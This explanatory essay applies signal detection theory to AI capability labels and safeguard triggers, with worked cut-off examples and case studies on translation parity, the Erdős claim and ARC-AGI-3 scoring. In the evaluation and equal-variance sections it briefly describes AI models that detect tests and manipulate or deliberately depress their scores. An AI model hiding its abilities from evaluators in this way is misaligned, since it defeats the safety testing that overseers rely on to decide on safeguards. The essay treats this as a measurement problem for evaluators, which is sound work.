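# False positives and false negatives in AI capability labels and safeguard triggers

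## Capability labels, safeguard triggers and the two ways each can be wrong

An AI capability scale is an ordered set of descriptions of what AI systems can do. Researchers have written some scales to describe progress, and companies have written others to decide when a system is dangerous enough to need extra protection. Anyone who uses either kind has to judge from incomplete evidence whether a system has reached a given level. A false positive is a judgment that the system has reached the level when it has not, and a false negative, or miss, is a judgment that it has not reached the level when it has.

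A label is a level on a scale of AI capability, and by itself it requires no action. A trigger is a capability level, named in a policy or a law, that requires added safeguards once the developer treats it as reached. Safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), limits on who may use a system, and protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

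### A ladder of labels

The best-known set of labels comes from *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do. The paper grades systems on performance and, separately, on whether they are narrow or general. Performance runs from Level 0 (no AI) through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Virtuoso to Level 5 (Superhuman), where a system outperforms everyone. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso one the 99th. The version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue (IBM's chess computer) and AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program) as narrow Virtuoso systems and marks general Virtuoso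 AI as "not yet achieved".

Morris and colleagues did not specify which tests would place a system at each level. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind take up that task in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They call the levels a first step and instead propose a profile across ten faculties, including reasoning, memory and social cognition. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues use skilled adults. The 99th percentile of the 2026 sample is therefore probably easier to reach than Virtuoso, which is the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Even if a system scored that high on all ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. They have time for this because reaching that score does not require anyone to act.

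### Thresholds that require safeguards

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three things a developer could tie its safeguards to: the computing power used in training, the capabilities of the finished model, and the estimated risk of harm. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger. Risk is the real concern, but estimates of it are still very unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use judgements about acceptable risk to help set them.

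Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, names four such thresholds in version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. They concern:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential;
- AI that can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop novel weapons of that kind;
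- AI with enough access and autonomy inside important institutions that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results;
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams, with AI research itself as the test case for now.

Each threshold triggers different safeguards. For the basic weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining classifiers, vetted access for trusted users and security controls. For automated research, it plans, among other things, to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats. The policy also contains stricter measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not commit to taking on its own, so some of these triggers impose firmer requirements than others.

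Anthropic's better-known term, AI Safety Level (ASL), is easy to mistake for a capability label. In the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, it referred to both models and safeguards. According to the changelog in the February 2026 edition, the company restricted the term to groups of safeguards in October 2024 and introduced "Capability Thresholds" as a separate concept. ASL-3 is therefore a set of protections that a model runs under.

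The same revision demoted one of the original triggers. Anthropic had planned to raise its safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. It concluded that the skills it had first listed did not call for ASL-3, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". The named skills stayed much the same, but reaching the threshold now triggers more testing instead of stronger safeguards.

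The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two capability levels. A model is High in an area such as cybersecurity or biology if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, defines Critical Capability Levels as points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels.

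### What an evaluation can establish

An evaluation tests an AI system under set conditions. Evaluators give the system tasks, score the results and compare the score with a reference score, often that of people on the same tasks. The result is evidence about a capability. This evidence is especially indirect for the weapons thresholds, because the decisive experiment would be to let an amateur try to build the weapon. Evaluators have to use stand-ins, such as exam questions about laboratory work.

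Burnell and colleagues list three reasons why a score can mislead even on harmless subjects. The tasks may be badly worded or too similar. They may fail to isolate the ability they are supposed to measure, or the system may have seen the answers in training. AI systems are also partly random, so one system can produce very different results when given the same long task twice. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and accept that the same model will look more or less intelligent depending on the software around it.

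Some of these faults bias results in a known direction. Leaked answers make a system look better than it is and so lead to false positives, while weak prompting hides ability and leads to false negatives. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best work, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Still, such a test can show that a model has an ability far more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. In its current policy, Anthropic also raises the concern that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect that they are being tested and manipulate the result.

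### The capability threshold and the cut-off

People commonly use "threshold" for two things. The capability threshold is the level of ability named in the scale or policy. The cut-off is how strong the evidence must be before someone concludes that a model has reached that level. Signal detection theory, which studies how to tell signals from noise, calls the cut-off the criterion. A policy revision can change either one without changing the other.

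In May 2026, Anthropic changed its capability threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could significantly help moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. The new one covers AI that can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists (a footnote suggests hundreds). These are different abilities, and a model might have one without the other.

Until October 2024, Anthropic used tests fixed in advance to decide whether a model had reached a capability threshold. It then began requiring an affirmative case that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold, so unclear evidence now counted towards stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 kept this rule, treating the lighter ASL-2 safeguards as appropriate only for models sufficiently far below the thresholds. Anthropic also complained that fixed tests could be too conservative,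 so it did not present the change simply as a move towards caution.

Sometimes one sentence sets both a capability threshold and a cut-off for how much evidence is needed to treat it as met. Anthropic counts its automated-research threshold as met if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline rate. If a normal year multiplied "effective" computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81. The doubling is a capability threshold, although it describes a company's research and not a single model. The policy also sets fairly low cut-offs, since Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, and it need only be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it.

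### What each error does

Take the rung "Competent AGI" on the ladder, and suppose that a respected laboratory announces a verdict on a new system.

| Label: "Competent AGI" | The system has the ability | The system lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: "reached" | Employers and governments plan on an accurate picture. | False positive: employers hand over work that the system botches, and the next such claim meets disbelief. |
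| Verdict: "not yet" | Miss: a labour ministry starts its planning some months late, until new tests correct the record. | Researchers go on working on weaknesses that are real. |

Now take Anthropic's basic weapons threshold, and suppose that the developer has to decide about a model it is about to release.

| Trigger: help with known chemical or biological weapons | The model has the ability | The model lacks the ability |
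|---|---|---|
| Verdict: "reached" | Classifiers stop a would-be attacker from getting help that would have mattered. | False positive: a biology student gets refusals from a model that could not have helped an attacker, and the developer pays for security it did not need. |
| Verdict: "not yet" | Miss: the model goes on sale without the classifiers, and someone with an undergraduate degree gets real help towards a weapon of mass killing. | The student gets an answer, and nobody is less safe for it. |

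Both kinds of label error do modest harm, and the false positive is probably worse. Late recognition corrects itself as evidence accumulates, whereas a premature announcement is hard to take back. For safeguard triggers, the false negative is worse, because a developer can switch off an unnecessary classifier but nobody can recall a weapon or a set of stolen weights. Most misses would likely cause no harm, since an attacker has to exist, choose that model, and manage everything the model cannot do for him. A miss therefore carries a small chance of an enormous loss, which is much harder to estimate than the harm from a false positive, such as a student's wasted afternoon.

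A capability label can become a trigger, whatever its scale is called. If a contract or statute attached duties to "Competent AGI", that level would be a trigger, and errors in applying it would have the same kinds of consequences as errors in other triggers.

The two tables suggest that the same evidence can justify "not yet" on a label and "yes" on a trigger, because the errors do different amounts of harm. This claim needs testing. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30 percent chance that a system has some ability. A published label of "reached" would probably be false, but adding safeguards may still be sensible, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

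In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators put the acceleration of its research below its threshold of a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to the private version of the report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private figures, and added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Someone keeping a descriptive record should then have written "not yet", while someone deciding on precautions could reasonably have acted because a crossing was plausible. Both would be using the same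 capability threshold and figures, but different cut-offs for how likely a crossing must be.

Two documents that Anthropic issued that November answer different questions, so they cannot show that the same evidence supports different verdicts. On the 9th, the company wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. On the 10th, it told investors that it had determined the threshold to be met. Zinner points out that the first statement is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go. Comparing the ladder with a weapons threshold has the same problem, because the two cover quite different abilities. A fair test has to hold the ability and the evidence constant.

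The claim also depends on the harms being as unequal as they appear in the second table. Refusing one student does far less harm than a mass killing, but a classifier runs on every conversation, and its false positives affect a great many people who were never going to hurt anyone. If the total harm from false positives came close to the expected harm of a miss, the case for a lower cut-off on triggers would fail, and developers would have to require about the same strength of evidence on both kinds of scale.

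## How the cost of each error sets the cut-off

Once someone has assigned a value to the harm from each error, signal detection theory can be used to calculate how unequal the two harms must be to justify moving the cut-off, and how far to move it. Engineers worked out the theory in the 1950s, and David Green and John Swets wrote its standard textbook for psychologists in 1966. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) treats the search for tumours, for HIV in blood and for cracks in aircraft wings as one problem with one solution. A diagnostician can get better evidence or choose a cut-off better suited to the job. Moving the cut-off costs almost nothing, but Swets, Dawes and Monahan found few fields in which anyone did it deliberately.

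### Two overlapping groups of scores

Glaucoma, an eye disease, often raises the pressure inside the eye. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, imagine a clinic that can test only this pressure. Readings below 10 always come from healthy eyes and readings above 40 from diseased ones, but readings in between can come from either. If the clinic diagnoses glaucoma at 20 or more, it catches 90 percent of diseased patients but misdiagnoses 50 percent of healthy ones. If it raises the cut-off to 35, it misdiagnoses very few healthy patients but misses more than half of the diseased ones.

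The hit rate is the share of real cases that score above the cut-off, and the miss rate is the share that do not. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that score above the cut-off.

The same reasoning applies to AI models, with evaluation scores in place of eye pressure. On average, models that have an ability get higher scores than models that lack it, but leaked answers, weak prompting and luck spread out each group's scores until the two groups overlap. The standard version of the theory assumes that both groups follow the bell-shaped normal curve and have the same spread. If scores are measured in units of that spread, with zero at the average of the models that lack the ability, then the average of the models that have it is d, the separation between the groups. Landy, in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, estimates d for an observer who said "yes" on 47 of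 60 trials with a signal and on 21 of 60 trials without one. He converts each rate into a position on the normal curve and subtracts one from the other, which gives about 1.17.

Lowering the cut-off raises both the hit rate and the false-positive rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the evaluator never says "reached", to the top right, where the evaluator always does. A larger d bends the curve towards the top left, where the hit rate is high and the false-positive rate is low. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen model with the ability outscores a randomly chosen model without it. That chance is 50 percent when d is 0, about 86 percent when d is 1.5 and about 98 percent when d is 3.

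### From prices to a cut-off

Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that a model has reached the capability threshold. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. Someone who says "reached" risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_FP. Someone who says "not yet" risks p × C_FN. Saying "reached" is the cheaper course when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

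p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The cut-off depends only on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. If they are equally bad, the evaluator should say "reached" whenever the model is more likely than not to have reached the capability threshold. If a false positive is five times as bad as a false negative, the probability must be above 5/6, or about 83 percent. If a false negative is 20 times as bad as a false positive, a probability above 1/21, or just under 5 percent, is enough.

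Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank may refuse a large card payment that is most likely genuine, because approving a fraudulent one would lose it more money. Doctors make a similar choice when a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung is allergic to the dye that the definitive test requires. According to *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, many physicians would start treating such a patient at a 5 to 10 percent probability of a clot.

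Landy defines each cost in the rule as how much better off one is for answering correctly instead of incorrectly, given the true state. For a trigger, C_FP is the loss the safeguards cause when the model is harmless. C_FN is the harm they would have prevented when the model is dangerous, which is less than the total harm from a catastrophe. If classifiers would stop only half of the attackers, only half of the expected harm belongs in C_FN. A developer with weak safeguards therefore has less reason to switch them on early, but a strong case for building better ones.

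The probability p depends partly on the test and partly on the base rate, the share of models that have the ability before anyone tests them. Bayes' rule separates the two. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a model with the ability gets this score than a model without it. The rule then becomes "say 'reached' when the likelihood ratio exceeds beta", where:

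beta = (prior odds against) × (C_FP / C_FN)

With a base rate of 20 percent, four models lack the ability for every one that has it, so the prior odds against a model having it are 4 to 1. Swets and colleagues credit the formula for beta, the best cut-off, to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Beta is also the slope of the ROC curve at its best point, so a strict evaluator works on the steep part near the bottom left and a lenient one on the flat part near the top right.

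For two normal curves of equal spread, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a score x is d × x − d²/2. Setting that equal to ln(beta) and solving for x gives the cut-off on the score itself:

cut-off = d/2 + ln(beta)/d

The term d/2 marks the point halfway between the two averages, where a score is equally likely in either group. The rest of the formula shifts the cut-off to account for base rates and costs, whose effects add because the formula takes the logarithm of their product. These effects often oppose each other. Bombs in luggage are so rare that a screener should demand strong evidence, but a missed bomb is so terrible that he should act on weak evidence. Landy calls this the screener's difficulty and notes that people are bad at finding the balance. Inspecting aircraft wings for cracks poses the same problem. Swets and colleagues observe that weighing lives against dollars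 favors a lenient cut-off, but because cracks are rare, a lenient cut-off would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft.

### One test, two verdicts

Suppose a label and a trigger cover the same ability and use the same test, the test has a d of 1.5, and 20 percent of the models tested have the ability. The costs below are invented.

A body that publishes labels considers a false announcement five times as bad as a late one. Its beta is 4 × 5 = 20, so its cut-off is 0.75 + 3.00/1.5, or about 2.75, which is far above 1.5, the average score of models that have the ability. A developer uses the same scores to trigger safeguards and considers a miss 20 times as bad as triggering them needlessly. Its beta is 4 × 1/20 = 0.2, so its cut-off is 0.75 − 1.61/1.5, or about −0.32, which is below the average score of models that lack the ability.

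| Use of the test | Cost of false positive to cost of miss | Probability needed | Cut-off | Hit rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, d = 1.5 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 2.75 | 11% | 0.3% |
| Trigger, d = 1.5 | 1 to 20 | 4.8% | −0.32 | 97% | 63% |
| Label, d = 3 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 2.50 | 69% | 0.6% |
| Trigger, d = 3 | 1 to 20 | 4.8% | 0.96 | 98% | 17% |

In a batch of 100 models, 20 have the ability. With the weaker test, the publisher gives the label to about two of those 20, and mislabels one of the other 80 in roughly one batch out of four. The developer catches 19 of the 20 but switches on safeguards for 50 models that did not need them, so outsiders can infer little about a model's ability from an activation alone. For 67 of the 100 models, the publisher writes "not yet" while the developer activates safeguards, and neither has made a mistake, given the costs of each error.

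A test with 63 percent false positives is of limited use. If a needless activation costs one unit and a miss costs 20, safeguarding all 100 models without testing would cost 80 units, while using the trigger costs about 64. The publisher also gains little from testing. Under its own error costs, never awarding the label costs 20 units per batch, and the best cut-off costs 19. With evidence this weak, the rule comes close to always activating the safeguards and never awarding the label.

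If better evidence raises d to 3, the trigger's false positive rate falls from 63 to 17 percent, its hit rate rises slightly, and its cost per batch drops from 64 units to about 22. The label's hit rate rises from 11 to 69 percent. Its false positive rate also rises slightly, from 0.3 to 0.6 percent, because the best cut-off is lower when scores are more informative. A publisher who wanted to avoid that increase could leave the cut-off at 2.75 and still catch 60 percent. The number of models on which the two verdicts differ falls from 67 to 19. Changing the costs only moves the cut-off, which trades one error for the other, so evaluators need better measurements to reduce both.

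The gap between the two cut-offs equals the natural logarithm of the label's cost ratio over the trigger's, divided by d, which here is ln(100)/1.5, or 3.07. The gap does not depend on the base rate. People can therefore disagree about how many models have the ability and still agree that the label needs a higher score than the trigger, as long as they agree that false positives are worse, relative to false negatives, for the label than for the trigger. If the trigger's cost ratio also rose to 5 to 1, the gap would be zero and this argument for two standards of proof would no longer hold.

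Manufacturers set the cut-offs for their HIV antibody tests when blood banks were using them to screen donations. Clinics then began using the tests to diagnose people, with the same cut-offs. A false positive wastes a pint of good blood at a blood bank, but in a clinic it sends a frightened, uninfected person for more tests. Swets and colleagues thought this difference justified some shift in the cut-offs. They could find no published reason for the original cut-offs, and they had heard that one company turned down software that would have let doctors choose their own.

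A cut-off that takes into account how bad each kind of error is may produce more errors overall. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) describes a simulation in which false alarms were penalized more heavily than misses. The most accurate cut-off was right 84 percent of the time and earned 7.1 points, while the cut-off that earned the most points, 7.5, was right 82 percent of the time. A developer who follows the trigger rule will likewise be wrong more often than one who puts the cut-off halfway, so counting wrong calls is a poor way to judge the developer's choice.

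### When nobody knows the prices

Nobody has a reliable figure for the costs. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, writes that decision makers in medicine are often unable or unwilling to reveal the cost ratio behind their thresholds, and sometimes do not know that they have one. Their thresholds still imply a ratio, because the formula can be solved for it. A developer who activates at a probability of 30 percent, and no lower, is treating a miss as 7/3 times as bad as a needless activation. Anyone who considers that ratio absurd for a weapons threshold has an argument against the cut-off. Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses the word "plausible" without a number, so outsiders cannot work out the ratio behind it.

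A rough cost ratio is often enough to begin with. Lynn and Barrett suggest using one where the separate payoffs are unknown, and mention a study of eyewitness line-ups that used 10 to 1. A bad guess matters more when the test is weaker. A tenfold error in the ratio moves the cut-off by 1.5 when d, the distance between the two groups, is also 1.5, and by half as much when d is 3. With the weaker test, treating a miss as being as bad as 200 needless activations instead of 20 raises the false-positive rate to 97 percent, so the developer might as well skip the test. This is a problem for catastrophic risks, because a large enough guess about the size of the catastrophe will always outweigh the evidence.

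The base rate is just as uncertain, and it has a large effect on each cut-off taken alone. If only 2 percent of models have the ability, the trigger's best cut-off rises from −0.32 to 1.35 and its hit rate falls from 97 to 56 percent, even if the weight given to each error stays the same. Base rates differed far more among groups that took HIV tests. Swets and colleagues report estimates from 30 infections per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics, which moves the best beta from about 3,000 to nearly 1. For AI models, the base rate is a belief about the next model and cannot come from a survey. It probably rises with each generation, so a cut-off that suited last year's models is likely to be too strict for this year's.

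People tend to adjust their cut-off too little even when they know the right numbers. Landy reports that when experimenters make signals rare or make one kind of error count more than the other, observers move their cut-off in the right direction but not as far as the formula requires. If safety committees behave the same way, they will set the cut-offs for both triggers and labels too close to the halfway point.

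Without a common rule, cut-offs also vary widely. In the 1970s the US Air Force carried 149 metal specimens around 17 bases and had 121 technicians look for cracks with ultrasound. False-positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100 percent. The technicians all inspected the same specimens, but nobody had told them how much evidence justified reporting a crack. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues, who build evaluations at the security firm Pattern Labs, recommend that AI evaluators start with the decision the result must inform and agree on thresholds during design. They worry about both errors, because an evaluation that is too strict leads to needless constraints and to a loss of trust when a real risk appears. It also makes sense to set the cut-off and the weight given to each error in advance, because a developer who chooses them after seeing the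 score can reach whichever verdict it prefers.

The theory would have weaknesses even with better guesses. Landy defines the gain from a decision as the average over many repetitions, which suits a baggage screener, but a developer decides about only a few models a year, each built on the last. If the trigger in the example made independent errors, it would miss two dangerous models in a row about once in 850 times. But if poor prompting hides an ability in one model, it will probably hide the same ability in its successor, and the chance of missing both could be close to the 3.4 percent chance of missing one. A long-run average is also a doubtful guide when one miss could do irreversible harm.

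Harm also comes in degrees. A model just over a capability threshold is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, yet the formula assigns the full cost of a miss to failing to flag the first and no cost to failing to flag the second. Elkan lets costs vary from case to case. In his illustrative example of card payments, the bank should refuse a 50-dollar payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 23 percent, and a 1,000-dollar payment once it reaches about 4 percent. By the same reasoning, a model sold worldwide could warrant a different cut-off from one available only to a few vetted laboratories, even if their test scores are identical.

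The cost of a false positive also depends on what the developer does about a "yes". In breast cancer diagnosis, a false alarm did less harm once surgeons could take a sample with a needle, and Swets and colleagues expected radiologists to have become more willing to raise one. Suppose a trigger led the developer to withhold the model altogether, at ten times the cost of adding classifiers, while a miss still cost 20 times as much as classifiers. The probability required to act would rise from under 5 to 33 percent. At d = 1.5, the false-positive rate would fall from 63 to 11 percent, but the hit rate would also fall, to 61 percent. Swets and colleagues therefore allow for graded actions, with several cut-offs on one scale. A developer could log conversations at a low probability, add classifiers at a somewhat higher one and withhold release only at a high one. It could also send doubtful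 cases to a second, more expensive test.

The analysis also assumes that scores vary equally with and without a signal. This assumption matters for models that hide what they can do. Landy works through a case in which scores with a signal vary three times as much as scores without one. The two curves then cross twice, and the best policy is to say "yes" to both very high and very low scores, because very low scores also come more often from cases with a signal. An AI system that recognised a test and held back might produce such low scores. An oddly poor result on a task that the model should manage, given its general skill, could then count as evidence that it has the ability.

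### Fixing the miss rate instead

An older way to choose a cut-off doesn't require assigning a cost to each error. In the 1930s, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson fixed the rate of one error at a level they would tolerate, then looked for the test that made the other error as rare as possible. In the usual form, as Swets and colleagues describe it, one sets the highest acceptable false-positive rate, say 10 percent, and maximises hits within that limit. This suits capability labels. For a safeguard trigger, one instead fixes the miss rate and minimises false positives.

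If a developer uses the same test with a d of 1.5 and tolerates 5 misses in every 100 models that have the ability, the cut-off is 1.5 − 1.645, or about −0.14, and the false-positive rate is 56 percent. Tolerating only 1 miss in 100 raises the false-positive rate to 80 percent. With a d of 3, the false-positive rates for the same two limits are 9 and 25 percent. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test for a fixed error rate is still a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, so the developer stays on the same ROC curve and only chooses the point on it differently.

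This method works better when people cannot agree on how much harm a catastrophe would do but can agree on how often a safety test may fail. It needs no base rate, which helps when no model has yet shown the ability being tested. A regulator could also write a maximum miss rate into a rule and ask for evidence that the test meets it, which would be hard to do with a private estimate of the harm from a pandemic.

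Choosing a fixed miss rate still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a needless activation. If 20 percent of models have the ability, a 5 percent miss rate amounts to treating one miss as 15 times as bad as a needless activation. If 2 percent have it, the same miss rate implies a ratio of nearly 190. A developer that keeps the same miss rate when the ability is rarer is therefore giving misses more weight, whether it means to or not, and will impose many needless safeguards.

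A fixed miss rate is also hard to verify. Measuring it requires a set of models that definitely have the ability, and for the weapons thresholds evaluators have no such set and don't want one. Inspectors of aircraft wings face a milder version of this problem, because they can confirm a crack only by destroying the specimen. False-positive rates are much easier to measure, since many old, weak models certainly lack the ability. Developers can therefore measure false positives, which matter more for labels, fairly well, but they have to estimate misses, which matter more for triggers. They could give the test to human experts and count how many fail, which would at least reveal whether the test is too hard. But an AI system may acquire the skill differently and fail different questions, so its miss rate could be well above or below the experts' rate.

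## Why a capability label should wait for strong evidence

The publisher in the worked example needed 83 percent confidence before it awarded a label, because the example assumed that a false announcement does five times the harm of a late one. The main reason to expect false announcements to do much more harm than late ones is that they make people less likely to believe the publisher, and a label is useful only while people believe it.

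One false announcement can sharply reduce trust in a laboratory. Suppose a reader gives odds of 4 to 1 that a laboratory is careful rather than careless. Assume that a careful laboratory's announcements are true 90 percent of the time, about the rate for the strict cut-off in the worked example. A careless laboratory's are true 46 percent of the time, the same test's rate with a cut-off halfway between the two groups. The reader should then give the laboratory's next announcement an 81 percent chance of being true. If it is false, the odds that the laboratory is careful drop to about 3 to 4, and the following announcement has only a 65 percent chance of being true. Each true announcement roughly doubles the odds, so the laboratory needs three true announcements to make up for one false one.

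A late label does less damage than a premature one, because careful laboratories often say "not yet" about systems that turn out to qualify. The publisher can also correct the date later, for example by announcing in September that a system released in March had already reached the level. This requires dated records and preferably a copy of the system that still runs. Retracting a premature label also corrects the record, but it doesn't remove the original claim from the articles and speeches that quoted it.

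### Human parity in translation

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, claimed that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowd workers scored one sentence at a time, from 0 to 100, on how accurately the translation conveyed the original meaning. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translations 68.5. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores.

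Defining parity as raters finding no difference puts the burden of proof in the wrong place for a capability label. Raters who miss subtle errors find fewer differences, so a weaker test makes parity easier to claim. The publisher can then announce an achievement because its test failed to find a problem. Anthropic's weapons thresholds use a similar rule, which is appropriate for triggering safeguards.

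Five months later, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations side by side. When the translators saw single sentences with the Chinese original, they preferred the human version in 86 of the 189 judgments that were not ties, so this test also found no significant difference. When they saw whole articles instead, they preferred the human version in 104 of 178, which was significant. Other professionals, who saw only the English, preferred the human version even for single sentences.

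The system translated each sentence separately, which caused inconsistencies that showed up in whole articles. In a six-sentence story about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used three different names, one of which replaced WeChat with Twitter.

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, found two more weaknesses. One was the choice of raters, because professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine than non-experts did. The other was that half of the Chinese sentences in the test set had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. Raters found no significant difference on those sentences, but they judged the human translation clearly better on sentences originally written in Chinese.

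One of the researchers also checked 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them, and found errors in 118 of the machine's translations and 81 of the professional's. A second professional's translation had errors in 103, so whether a machine reaches "human level" also depends a good deal on which translator it is compared with. These were small experiments on one language pair and one kind of text. But in 2019, the organisers of the field's main annual contest switched to original texts and let raters see whole documents, and an English-to-Czech system that had beaten human translators under the old rules lost to them.

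Hassan and colleagues made a narrower claim than the one their critics sometimes tested, and others could check it quickly because the team published its data. Their paper also contains some evidence for the credibility argument. They wrote that claims of human-quality translation draw negative reactions from researchers and users, and called this understandable because earlier announcements had been "overly optimistic". *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), another reassessment of the Microsoft claim, mentions Google's 2016 claim to be "bridging the gap" between human and machine translation, and the company SDL's later claim to have "cracked" translation from Russian.

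Other companies' optimism was therefore partly to blame for Microsoft's difficulties, and Microsoft's own claim probably made things harder for the next company. A publisher bears only some of the harm from its false positives, so it is likely to choose a lower cut-off than would be best for everyone who relies on such claims.

### Ten unsolved problems that had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which are open. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".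 By "open" he meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

A message to Bloom would have settled the matter before the announcement. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts, and that the fuss overshadowed GPT-5's success in finding relevant papers in a scattered literature. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". One columnist's reaction does not show how many readers lost trust, but it is the kind of loss of trust that the argument predicts, since she counted one failed claim against the whole programme.

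That discount may have been a mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* credited a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving longstanding open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory. If OpenAI is right, its models acquired the ability described in its 2025 claim less than a year after that claim. Readers who had learned to ignore such announcements would have been slow to notice. A false positive on a label can therefore lead its readers to miss a real capability later.

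### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation that runs it, ARC Prize, tested about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve every game. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores under two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a task). The standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It shows the model the game and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra's best score with it was 62.7 percent. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With that harness,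 Astra scored 99.9 percent, and 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

Either figure can be defended. Burnell and colleagues, who prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, would have reason to favour the higher one. OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness understated Sol's ability, and showed Sol finishing a game on which no frontier model had got past the first level under the official conditions. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the official harness, which also allows fair comparisons between companies.

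The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. The comparison was unfair because Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large jump. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back to 4.2 percent. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points.

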